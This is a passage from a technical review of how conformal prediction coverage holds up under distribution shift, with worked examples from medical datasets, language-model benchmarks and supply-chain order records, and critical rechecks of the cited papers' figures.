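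The two datasets may also define the disease differently. Eniolade labelled the American patients using creatinine, a waste product in the blood, measured during one hospital stay, and acute illness can raise creatinine temporarily. But if logistic regression did diagnose everyone with the disease, coverage would reach 90% only if 65 of the 74 patients labelled as disease-free actually had it. A different definition could hardly change that many labels.

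Eniolade describes the test as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance. This is the right reading, since few hospitals would knowingly run a model with seven invented inputs.

The lowest home coverage was 80%, for logistic regression. With 60 calibration and 61 test patients, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so 80% is low but could be due to chance. Eniolade attributes it to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on their accuracy.

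### Pancreatic cancer and the trouble with labels

Pancreatic tumours fall into two main subtypes, classical and basal-like, which respond differently to chemotherapy. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained a classifier on gene activity in 140 tumours from one American research collection and tested it on 150 from another. They compared four conformal procedures:

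- split conformal prediction with a threshold for each subtype;
- the same method with likelihood-ratio weights;
- CV+, which trains several models on different parts of the data so that every case can serve for calibration;
- conformal risk control, which limits an expected loss, in this case the rate of misses.

| Procedure | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% | Nominal 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
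| Weighted | 84.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| CV+ | 78.0% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Conformal risk control | 85.3% | 84.7% | 84.7% |

Yasar and colleagues conclude that all four procedures reach a ceiling near 85%, and that all four meet the 80% target. CV+ does neither.

The other three give similar results because they return almost the same sets. At a nominal 95%, nearly every set contained exactly one label, so coverage matched the classifier's accuracy of about 85%. Reweighting did not move the threshold far enough to admit a second label, which was the only way it could have raised coverage.

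The ceiling is also partly due to the very small calibration sample of 21 tumours, nine of them in the rarer subtype. When each subtype has its own threshold, the standard formula needs at least 19 cases per subtype for a 95% set. With fewer, it would have returned both labels for every tumour and so covered them all. The split method here used a plain quantile without the formula's finite-sample correction. Conformal risk control included the correction and pooled the two subtypes, but even with no shift, a threshold from 21 cases would have a true coverage of 85.3% or less about 4% of the time.

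When Yasar and colleagues raised the calibration sample to 70, split conformal coverage at a nominal 95% rose to 93.3%, although a fifth of the tumours then got no single answer. Coverage was 82.0% at a nominal 90% and 76.7% at a nominal 80%. They take the remaining shortfalls as proof that the shift, not the sample size, is the main cause. The 8-point gap at 90% suggests a real shift, since the standard deviation for samples of this size is about 4 points. But the gap at 95% shrank from 10 points to less than 2, so the small sample probably explains much of the original ceiling on coverage.

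The labels are another weak point. The researchers standardised each gene's activity within each collection of tumours, averaged the activity of 25 classical genes and of 25 basal-like genes for each tumour, and assigned the subtype with the higher average. A tumour's label therefore depends on which other tumours are in the collection. PurIST, an established classifier that uses a fixed rule, agreed with these labels for 79% of the source tumours but only 71% of the target tumours. In all 44 disagreements in the target, the study's rule chose basal-like and PurIST chose classical. The model's predictions agreed with PurIST for 87% of the target tumours. Some of the recorded misses may therefore reflect disagreement about where to draw the line between the subtypes, which changing the threshold cannot resolve.

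Recalibrating on 37 labelled tumours from the target domain raised coverage to at least the nominal level. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes collecting a new labelled calibration set for each domain, and *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports recalibrating on 1,000 external blood cell images.

### Photographs of eyes and skin, and outlines on scans

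Recent image studies fall between the sepsis and kidney results. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, from 2026, grades eye damage caused by diabetes. It calibrates on one collection of retinal photographs, APTOS, and tests on another, IDRiD. Every combination of network and score met the nominal 90% coverage on APTOS and fell short on IDRiD. Coverage fell more for EfficientNet-B0, to 66% with THR, 67% with RAPS, 71% with APS and 77% with a score designed for ordered grades. The ordered score also had higher coverage than THR on APTOS, 94% against 90.5%, so part of its advantage existed before the shift.

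A 2026 study of skin lesions, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, found a milder loss when the camera changed. With a threshold for each class, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. The average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 labels, which limited the loss but did not prevent it, and the share of sets with a single label fell from 51% to 26%. Coverage also varied more between training runs. Its standard deviation across five runs was 1.2 points on the original devices and 5.2 points on the new ones, so a tester with one run could have seen a gap of nearly zero or of more than 10 points.

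Many systems for CT and MRI scans outline an organ or a tumour instead of choosing a label. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) defines coverage for this task as the probability that the predicted region contains the whole true structure. A large enough region always contains the structure, and the paper warns that regions with this guarantee often severely overestimate its volume. A test across scanners should therefore report the region's volume alongside coverage, as a test of a classifier reports set size.

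### Differences between patient groups

Coverage can differ between patient groups at a single hospital, so overall coverage can change at a new hospital with a different mix of patients. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) predicts how the volumes of two brain structures change over time. Using one threshold for everybody gave bands of similar width in all groups, but these were too narrow for Black and Asian participants, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with two copies of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the bands and raised coverage in those groups to the nominal level.

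Separate thresholds do not always make coverage much more even across groups. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, set one for each of six skin types, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. With APS at a nominal 90%, their measure of the difference in coverage between skin types fell only from 0.026 to 0.024, while the same measure for set size rose from 3.5 labels to 9.7. People with the lightest and darkest skin got the largest sets. The darkest type made up only about 4% of the collection, so its threshold was set from few images.

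Hospitals do not always record the relevant patient group, so one option is to adapt the threshold to each patient using similar calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that this sometimes improved coverage in clinical subgroups, but often with much larger prediction sets and results that varied between random seeds and data splits. The paper proposes forming groups at random instead, which requires no sensitive attributes.

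### Thresholds by missing measurement

You et al. tested grouping records by whether they contain a particular measurement, which every hospital can do. A test result may be missing because of how ill the patient seemed or how the hospital works. They predicted death in hospital from the first day in intensive care, with a nominal coverage of 90%. They used 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals and 58,879 patients from six care units of the MIMIC-IV hospital.

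Each trial used separate hospitals or units for training the model, choosing a measurement, supplying the calibration scores and testing. The method chose the measurement whose share of missing values varied most between hospitals. In eICU, this was urine output in half of the ten trials and bicarbonate, a blood measurement, in the other half. The method then set separate thresholds for patients with and without that measurement.

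You and colleagues compared this with a single threshold for everyone. Their gap is the larger of the two groups' absolute differences between measured coverage and 90%, so overcoverage counts too.

| Data and model | One threshold | Two thresholds | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, logistic regression | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| eICU, boosted trees | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| eICU, neural network | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
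| MIMIC-IV, logistic regression | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, boosted trees | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, neural network | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The gap shrank in all six settings, though the improvement for boosted trees in eICU could be due to chance. In that setting, the two methods produced different prediction sets for only 1% of patients.

Separate thresholds cannot remove the whole gap, as a bound from You and colleagues shows. With a single threshold, the expected coverage error in a group is at most the sum of two Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, also used in the biopsy study, plus small terms for sample size and tied scores. The first distance is between the group's calibration scores and everyone's. The second is between the group's scores at the calibration hospitals and its scores at the new ones. Separate thresholds eliminate the first distance but leave the second, which measures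 the shift between hospitals.

Grouping patients by predicted risk often did better than grouping them by missing measurement. With three risk groups, the coverage gap was smaller in five of the six settings, even though it was measured on the missing-measurement groups. With two risk groups, so that both methods had two thresholds, it was smaller in three of the six. You et al. also checked every other eligible measurement, between 46 and 106 in each trial, and took the worst group. On this test, risk grouping did better in all six settings, with somewhat larger prediction sets. Unlike risk grouping, grouping by missing measurement guarantees coverage for those particular groups when patients are exchangeable.

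### Why the gains shrink within hospitals

These results pool patients from all the test hospitals. You and colleagues also computed the gap separately within each of 76 eICU hospitals and averaged the results. The improvement from using two thresholds instead of one then fell to 0.45 points for logistic regression and 0.04 for the neural network. For boosted trees, two thresholds were 0.23 points worse. None of the three differences was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

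Part of the explanation is that pooling changes how much each hospital counts. Take one group, such as patients without a urine measurement. Let e be the group's coverage at a hospital minus 90%, p the group's share of that hospital's patients, and p̄ its share of all patients. Then

pooled error = average of e over hospitals + Cov(p/p̄, e),

where both the average and the covariance weight hospitals by their total number of patients. The covariance is positive if coverage of the group tends to be higher where the group is common.

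Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each and the target coverage is 90%. At the first, 100 patients lack the measurement and the prediction sets cover 80% of them, an error of −10 points. At the second, 300 lack it and the sets cover 92% of them, an error of +2 points. The average error across hospitals is −4 points, but pooling the 400 patients gives 89% coverage, an error of −1 point. The 3-point difference comes from the covariance between each hospital's share of these patients and its coverage error. If every hospital had the same share, the two averages would agree.

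The other part is cancellation, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with 98% and 82% coverage whose pooled gap was zero. You and colleagues separated the effects by moving from the pooled gap to the within-hospital gap in three steps:

1. Give each hospital the same weight for both groups, according to its total number of patients.
2. Take absolute errors at each hospital before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions no longer cancel.
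3. Pick the worse group within each hospital, instead of one worse group for all hospitals.

The table shows the change in the gap, in percentage points, from using two thresholds instead of one. Negative numbers are improvements. The table includes only eICU hospitals with patients in both groups, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier results.

| Measure of the gap | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
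|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −2.08 | −0.52 | −1.24 |
| After step 1 | −1.78 | +0.19 | −0.77 |
| After step 2 | −0.64 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| After step 3 | −0.72 | +0.20 | −0.07 |

For boosted trees, the sign changes at step 1, so the reversal comes entirely from the weighting of hospitals. For the other two models, the largest loss comes at step 2. Their two thresholds produced errors that offset one another across hospitals, which improved the pooled figure without helping any single hospital.

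Noise may exaggerate the shrinkage. The measured absolute error can be positive even when true coverage is exactly 90%, and some hospitals had fewer than 40 patients in a group. In a simulation with known score distributions, You and colleagues found that testing 25 patients per hospital and group gave the wrong winner, or a tie, 64% of the time, compared with 2% for 1,000 patients. Reversals can also occur without noise, as they do in populations that You and colleagues constructed with exactly known coverage.

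The MIMIC-IV improvements do not shrink in this way, because each trial tested a single care unit and there was nothing to pool. They are weak evidence about other hospitals, because all six units were in one hospital.

### Deaths and survivors

The most serious failure in the study was low coverage of patients who died, which none of these gaps shows. For boosted trees in eICU with two thresholds, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets contained death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Mortality was below 11%, so if a predictor is allowed to miss 10% of patients, nearly all of those it misses can be patients who died. These figures imply that coverage of survivors was at most 98.6%.

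The size of the failure depends on the scale of the predicted probabilities. You et al. multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated. The ranking of patients did not change and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, but coverage of deaths rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by four lowered it to 2.4%. A tester who checked only overall coverage and the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients would miss the difference.

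Setting thresholds by outcome and predicted risk together raised coverage of deaths to 90.8% in eICU and 90.6% in MIMIC-IV, but 64% and 61% of patients, respectively, got a set with both outcomes. Yang and colleagues' sepsis predictor, which set thresholds by outcome alone, covered 87% of deaths in eICU and returned both outcomes for 39% of patients. All of its patients had sepsis, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

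## Checking coverage of language models on new subjects and tasks

A language model produces text, so a tester first has to decide what the prediction set contains and what counts as a miss. Testers do this in three main ways, depending on the task.

### Options, sampled answers and claims

In multiple choice, the model takes the question and its options as input and assigns a probability to each option letter. Once rescaled to sum to one, these probabilities work like those of any classifier, so THR and APS apply unchanged. A miss is a prediction set that doesn't contain the correct letter.

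Open-ended questions have no fixed list of labels, so *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) samples several answers from the model and uses them as the candidates. The prediction set contains the answers whose scores pass the threshold, and it counts as a miss if none of them is acceptable. A miss is unavoidable when none of the sampled answers is acceptable. The paper keeps such questions in the calibration data because dropping them would make the calibration questions easier than the ones users will ask.

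For a long text, the usual approach is to delete doubtful claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, describe the steps:

1. Split each calibration answer into single claims and label each one true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence, for example by how well a reference text supports it.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true.
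4. Take the conformal quantile of these cut-offs as the threshold, and delete any claim in a new answer that does not exceed it.

Suppose an answer has three true claims with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and a false claim with confidence 0.6. Its cut-off is 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. An answer is a miss only if it still contains a false claim after filtering. Losing true claims, even all of them, does not count. If a filter empties 40% of answers, and 85% of the others contain only true claims, its measured coverage is 91%. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers are non-empty and how many of those contain only true claims.

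### From one exam subject to another

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, ran an early test on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They applied THR at a nominal 90% to LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on 16 subjects. When the calibration and test questions were random halves of the same subject, coverage was close to 90% for all 16, as expected.

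They then calibrated on one subject and tested on another. Coverage fell to about 83% when they calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics. It stayed closer to 90% when both subjects came from clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology, which are related and on which the model had similar accuracy. Each subject had its own prompts and worked examples, so these tests changed the prompt along with the subject.

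The 83% is weak evidence by itself. A subject could have as few as 100 questions. If two subjects have 100 questions each, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, even after averaging over many random splits. The 16 subjects give 240 ordered pairs, and some will show a drop this large by chance.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from 16 open models, about 10,000 questions and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models the median pair was also below 90%.

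A median coverage near 90% is compatible with very large shifts because, apart from sampling noise, coverage can fall short in only one direction of each pair of subjects. If the threshold from subject A covers less than 90% of subject B, then B's own threshold must be higher, and it will cover at least 90% of A. The size of the worst drops is therefore better evidence than the median. For the same reason, it may be better to calibrate on the subject where the true answers score worse, if the user can accept larger sets.

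Only the scores matter, so two subjects with no shared vocabulary can use the same threshold if the model is right, wrong and unsure in similar proportions on both. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on the loss that reflects this. Their correction, which gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject, raised median coverage for every model.

### From school mathematics to graduate science

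In *C-GRPO* (November 2026), Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues present a training method that uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a model should sample for each question. To test a larger change of task, they also trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, then applied the threshold to harder collections at a target coverage of 88%.

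The score is a version of APS that uses how often the model sampled each answer in place of the answer's probability. An answer the model never sampled gets the worst possible score, 1.

| Test questions | Estimated distance from GSM8K | Stated lower bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra (competition algebra) | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
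| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

With 200 calibration questions and 200 to 400 test questions, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 3 points. The loss on MATH-Algebra could therefore be partly due to chance, but the losses on the last two collections are too large for that.

The stated lower bound is the target minus the estimated total variation distance and another half a point for the finite calibration sample. But a reader can usually tell a school word problem from a graduate physics question, so the true distance between GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond must be close to 1. That would make the bound uninformative, as in the earlier example of a scanner that marks every image.

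Fayyazi and colleagues obtain much smaller distances because they estimate them from three summaries: the share of questions solved, the variance of response length and the overlap in wording with the calibration questions. Apart from estimation error, a distance between summaries can be smaller than the full distance but never larger. Subtracting it from the target therefore doesn't give a guaranteed lower bound on coverage, although measured coverage was above the resulting value in all four rows. Calculating the share of questions solved also requires the correct answers, which are enough to measure coverage directly.

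The measured coverage of 70.4% on GPQA-Diamond is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Unless the threshold is 1, which admits every answer, coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which the model samples the correct answer at least once. The method normally sets its target 5 points below this share. In a separate test with training on each collection, the targets were 80% for MATH-Algebra, 74% for MATH-500 and 44% for GPQA-Diamond, which imply shares of about 85%, 79% and 49%. Coverage of 70.4% would require a model trained on school mathematics to sample the correct answer for far more GPQA-Diamond questions than one trained on GPQA-Diamond itself.

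For MATH-500, a ceiling near 79% would account for most of the 11-point gap. Lowering the threshold for including sampled answers cannot recover an answer the model never gave. Raising the ceiling would take more samples or a better model.

### Claim filters under a change of model or topic

Chen and colleagues tested claim filters with two calibration sets. One contained 50 human-labelled examples generated by GPT-4. The other contained the test model's answers to 50 questions from the same collection as the test data. The test answers came from small open models and covered biographies, mathematics and search-engine questions.

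With the GPT-4 calibration data, the share of answers containing only true claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics. Some filters that checked claims against a reference text still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims. Their results were different again with answers from Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M. The change of model may not be the only cause of these differences, because people labelled the GPT-4 claims and another language model labelled the test claims. Chance also matters when a threshold is set from only 50 answers, since its true coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

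In a synthetic test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as they replaced more claims. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored factuality to the target but left far more answers empty.

A change in the mix of topics can also affect coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a standard filter on inventions and landmarks together. The filter met the target on average but not within each topic, so a user who asks mostly about the weaker topic would see more false claims than the target allows. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) likewise found average recall near the target for hallucination detectors, but recall varied more under standard conformal prediction than under the paper's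 own method.

### Reviews and comments from new people

Coverage has fallen less for ordinary text classifiers. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* found near-nominal coverage on CivilComments and Amazon reviews, but its classifiers used the weighted frequencies of 1,000 words, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* used BERT, an older language model, to predict star ratings in Amazon reviews, and treated each reviewer as a separate domain. Two methods designed for unseen domains had higher coverage on new reviewers than the other methods. Coverage may therefore be poor for some reviewers even when the average gap is small.

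### Reworded questions and edited prompts

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording questions affects coverage in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They calibrated on original multiple-choice questions at 90% nominal coverage and tested on versions that a language model had reworded. In the first pair of results in the table, each option's score is the negative logarithm of its probability under one wording. In the second pair, it is the negative logarithm of its average probability over several paraphrases.

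| Model and task | One wording, original | One wording, reworded | Averaged, original | Averaged, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reading comprehension | 90.5% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, commonsense | 89.8% | 89.2% | 89.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, dialogue | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, summaries | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 88.2% |
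| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 89.0% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Phi-3-small, MMLU | 90.0% | 87.2% | 90.3% | 84.5% |

With one wording of each question, coverage never fell by more than 3 points. Averaging over paraphrases made the loss larger in every row, probably because the test questions were reworded twice, once to create the shift and once to produce the paraphrases, which moved them further from the originals. The method's theory assumes that a paraphrase of a paraphrase has the same distribution as a paraphrase of the original. Xin and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal states, using labelled questions and their paraphrases. With this classifier, the averaged score covered at least 90% of the reworded questions in all seven settings.

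Rounding probably distorted the THR results on the dialogue task. THR covered 99% of both original and reworded questions, but its sets averaged 5.7 of the six options. THR and the logarithmic score rank answers identically, so their sets should agree. However, when the model gives a correct answer a tiny probability, one minus that probability rounds to exactly 1. If this happens often enough, the threshold becomes 1 and every option enters the set. Testers can avoid this problem by working with log-probabilities.

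A change of prompt can also make a threshold obsolete. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers only when the model is confident enough, with a limit of 10% errors among the questions it answers. They found that recalibration could restore this error guarantee after the prompt changed. The guarantee applies to selective answering rather than set coverage, but both depend on a threshold for the model's confidence.

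### A changed model behind the same interface

An operator can change how a model runs without changing its name or its weights. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect on eight small models, using 12 combinations of temperature and quantization. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

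The table shows THR coverage averaged over the models when they ran in a four-bit format at a temperature of 0.5. "Matched" means calibration used the same configuration. The other columns give the mean and the worst result over the 11 other calibration configurations.

| Questions | Matched | Mismatched, mean | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
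| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth collection, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

Lowering the temperature can cause misses. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and THR includes those above 28%, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling, which gives about 69%, 25%, 3% and 3%. The options are still in the same order, but the set now contains only the first, so it misses the correct answer if that is the second option.

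Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature or quantization alone can cause the losses. Their main comparisons do not establish this for quantization, because the mismatched averages always include calibrations at other temperatures. Salem and colleagues found their selective-answering method robust to quantization. An operator who controls both settings can avoid the problem by recording them and recalibrating when either changes.

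A provider's update to the model is harder to guard against because the user may not know about it. New weights could raise or lower the scores. The experiments with GPT-4 claims and with changed settings suggest by analogy that an update could reduce coverage, but neither tested successive releases of one model.

### Benchmark questions seen in training

If the calibration questions were in a model's training data, the model may give their correct answers unusually high probabilities. The threshold will then be too strict for new questions. This is the same problem as calibrating any model on its training data, except that the user may have no access to that data to check for overlap.

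The overlap between benchmark questions and training data is well documented. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large web corpus used for training language models and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, 16.2% in MMLU-Pro and 32.6% in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The effect on confidence is less certain. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) argues that exposure to a 2015 question set probably inflates models' confidence, but does not measure the effect separately. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that exposure raises benchmark scores but mostly preserves the ranking of models. Coverage could still change even if the ranking doesn't, because it depends on the absolute level of the scores.

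None of these three works measures coverage, but the largest possible loss can be calculated. Suppose a share c of the calibration questions is memorised and the rest resemble new questions. In the worst case, every memorised question scores below the threshold. With a large calibration sample and a nominal 90%, coverage of new questions is then (0.9 − c)/(1 − c). This gives 86% for MMLU's 27.7%, and would give 80% if half the questions were memorised. The real share for MMLU could be higher than 27.7%, because a model may have seen paraphrases or sources outside the searched corpus.

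As with other overlap between calibration and training data, a random split will not reveal this loss. The tester needs questions written after the model's training cutoff. *Infini-gram mini* found that new benchmarks gradually turn up in later web data, so the tester also has to keep replacing the questions.

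## Foreseeing which tabular models will lose coverage

Table columns have names, so a tester can find out which ones a model relies on before anyone uses it. This is much harder with pixels or words. Lee (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift* (retitled *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* in the revised version), investigated whether such a check can predict a loss of coverage.

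### Eight order fields through COVID-19

The data are supply-chain records, and each of the eight tasks is to predict one field of a sales order, such as the payment terms. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on orders from before February 2020. Lee then used half of the orders from February to July 2020 to set an APS threshold for 90% coverage, and the other half to check it. The test used orders from after July. The table gives results over 50 random seeds.

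| Field to predict | Classes | Coverage, Feb–July | Mean coverage, later | Median coverage, later | Mean drop (points) | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
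| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 82.1% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 92.3% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

The drop compares later coverage with coverage in the calibration period, not with the nominal 90%. It ranges from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points, although every task had the same calendar shift.

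Some of the means don't represent a typical model. For shipping point, most seeds lost almost no coverage, but a few failed badly. For sales group, most seeds had almost no coverage, though a few did well.

Sales group also failed the source check, with 83.6% coverage before the test period began. A random half of the same orders should have given about 90% or more. The first version describes a random split, but the revision describes a split into first and second halves. If the revision is correct, some of the shift may already have occurred within the calibration period.

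For comparison, Lee trained on orders from 2018, calibrated on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points of coverage, so someone who tested these models over an ordinary year would have found nothing wrong.

### One column with half the weight

The last column of the table shows concentration, which Lee proposes as a warning. It is calculated from SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input columns according to how much each column changed the prediction. An input column's importance is the average size of its SHAP values over many cases and all classes. Concentration is the top input column's share of the total importance.

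For shipping condition, the top column was the sales document number, which identifies a single transaction. In the first version, its importance is 9.00 out of a total of about 20, so concentration on the orders after July is 45%. In the revision, Lee calculates concentration on the calibration-period orders, where it would be available before deployment, and gets 50.7%.

Document numbers are of little use for predicting new orders, because only 2% of the numbers that occurred in the training or test period occurred in both. A decision tree still sends an unfamiliar number down one of its branches and returns probabilities learned from unrelated old orders. If those probabilities strongly favour one wrong class, APS returns a small set that leaves out the correct class. A model that uses several columns is more likely to have some that still indicate the correct class.

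Lee calls the failing models confidently wrong. As coverage for shipping condition collapsed, the average prediction set shrank from 7.0 labels to 3.0. The models spread their probability over fewer classes than before in all three tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage, and over more classes in the other four tasks for which Lee reports this. In the three worst cases, uncertainty was therefore as misleading a warning sign as set size was on ImageNet-R.

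This explanation is incomplete, because document numbers are new in ordinary years too. They were presumably just as new between February and July 2020, when coverage of shipping condition was 93.5%, and in the 2019 comparison, when coverage fell by half a point. Something else must have changed after July 2020. The revision also does not include the document number among the six input columns it lists for the order-level tasks.

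The reported accuracies are another reason for doubt. On shipping condition, accuracy rose by 11.9 points between the calibration period and the test, while coverage fell to 21.8%. If every prediction set contains the model's first choice, coverage cannot be lower than accuracy, so accuracy would have been at most 22% in the test and 10% in the calibration period, unless the accuracy figures come from an unusual run.

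Alternatively, some sets may have left out a correct first choice. Without randomisation, a first choice with a probability of 0.98 has an APS score of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.95 would exclude it and leave the set empty. The average true-class score on this task rose from 0.54 to 0.98, which could reflect either confident mistakes or confident correct answers. Counting the empty sets would help distinguish between the two.

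### Why shift detectors miss the difference

Standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of their signal had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in coverage, compared with 0.83 for concentration.

The design of the tasks explains much of this contrast. Five of them predict different fields of the same orders from the same six columns, so a detector that compares only the inputs must give the same reading for all five, even though their coverage drops range from 0.1 to 77.1 points. Changes in how often each label occurs predicted the drops no better. Based on the figures in the revision, their rank correlation with the drop is about 0.12, and measuring them requires labels from the test period. Concentration can distinguish the five tasks because it depends on what each model learned.

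### How well the warning holds up

The correlation is based on only eight tasks, and Lee tried five ways of measuring concentration, including the share of the top two or three columns. Correcting for that choice raises the p-value from 0.010 to 0.050. The first version reported a weaker correlation, 0.71. The result also depends on using mean coverage over seeds. With the median coverages in the table, the shipping point task shows hardly any loss, and the correlation falls to 0.5. A correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

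Lee suggests treating a concentration above 40% as a warning. This flags five of the eight tasks. Coverage collapsed on three of them, and sales office was a false alarm. The fifth, shipping point, counts as a hit by its mean drop and a false alarm by its median, which probably explains why the revision counts two false alarms in one place and one in another. Lee attributes the good coverage of sales office to a second column whose values stayed stable. A simpler explanation is that nearly all orders have the same answer, since coverage was already 99.9% before the shift.

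The 40% cut-off came from these same eight tasks, so other data give a fairer test. Lee applied it to eight public datasets and reports a correlation of 0.85 over all 16. But four of the eight are controls without any shift, on which coverage should hold whatever the concentration. The other four are more informative:

- **Forest cover in a new wilderness area:** concentration was 49.8%, and coverage fell by 81.8 points.
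- **Network attacks:** concentration was only 21.1%, but coverage fell by 15.9 points on average and by 73.5 with the worst seed.
- **Gas sensors that drift over time:** concentration was 7.3%, and coverage held.
- **Physical activity of new people:** concentration was 19.2%, and coverage held.

The warning therefore predicted one collapse and missed another. Lee left out a Stack Overflow dataset because it has only three classes. Its concentration was 48.9%, and its coverage rose by 7 points. Including it lowers the overall correlation to 0.65.

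Changing LightGBM's settings, such as tree depth, hardly affected the correlation on the original eight tasks, but changing the type of model did. XGBoost and CatBoost in the next table are other implementations of boosted trees, while a random forest averages trees trained independently.

| Model | Mean drop, eight tasks | Largest drop | Correlation, concentration and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (main study) | 33.6 | 77.1, payment terms | 0.83 |
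| CatBoost | 9.8 | 61.8, shipping point | 0.67 |
| XGBoost | 27.4 | 80.4, shipping point | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 47.7 | 82.3, shipping point | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 15.4 | 50.0, sales group | 0.30 |

Only LightGBM's correlation is statistically significant. CatBoost had a concentration of 53.7% on shipping condition and lost 1.1 points of coverage, while the neural network had 27.5% on sales group and lost 78.4 points, so a low concentration does not mean a neural network will keep its coverage. CatBoost's small average loss is weak evidence for choosing it because it comes from a single seed, as do the results for XGBoost and the forest. Losses vary so much between seeds that another run might give quite different results.

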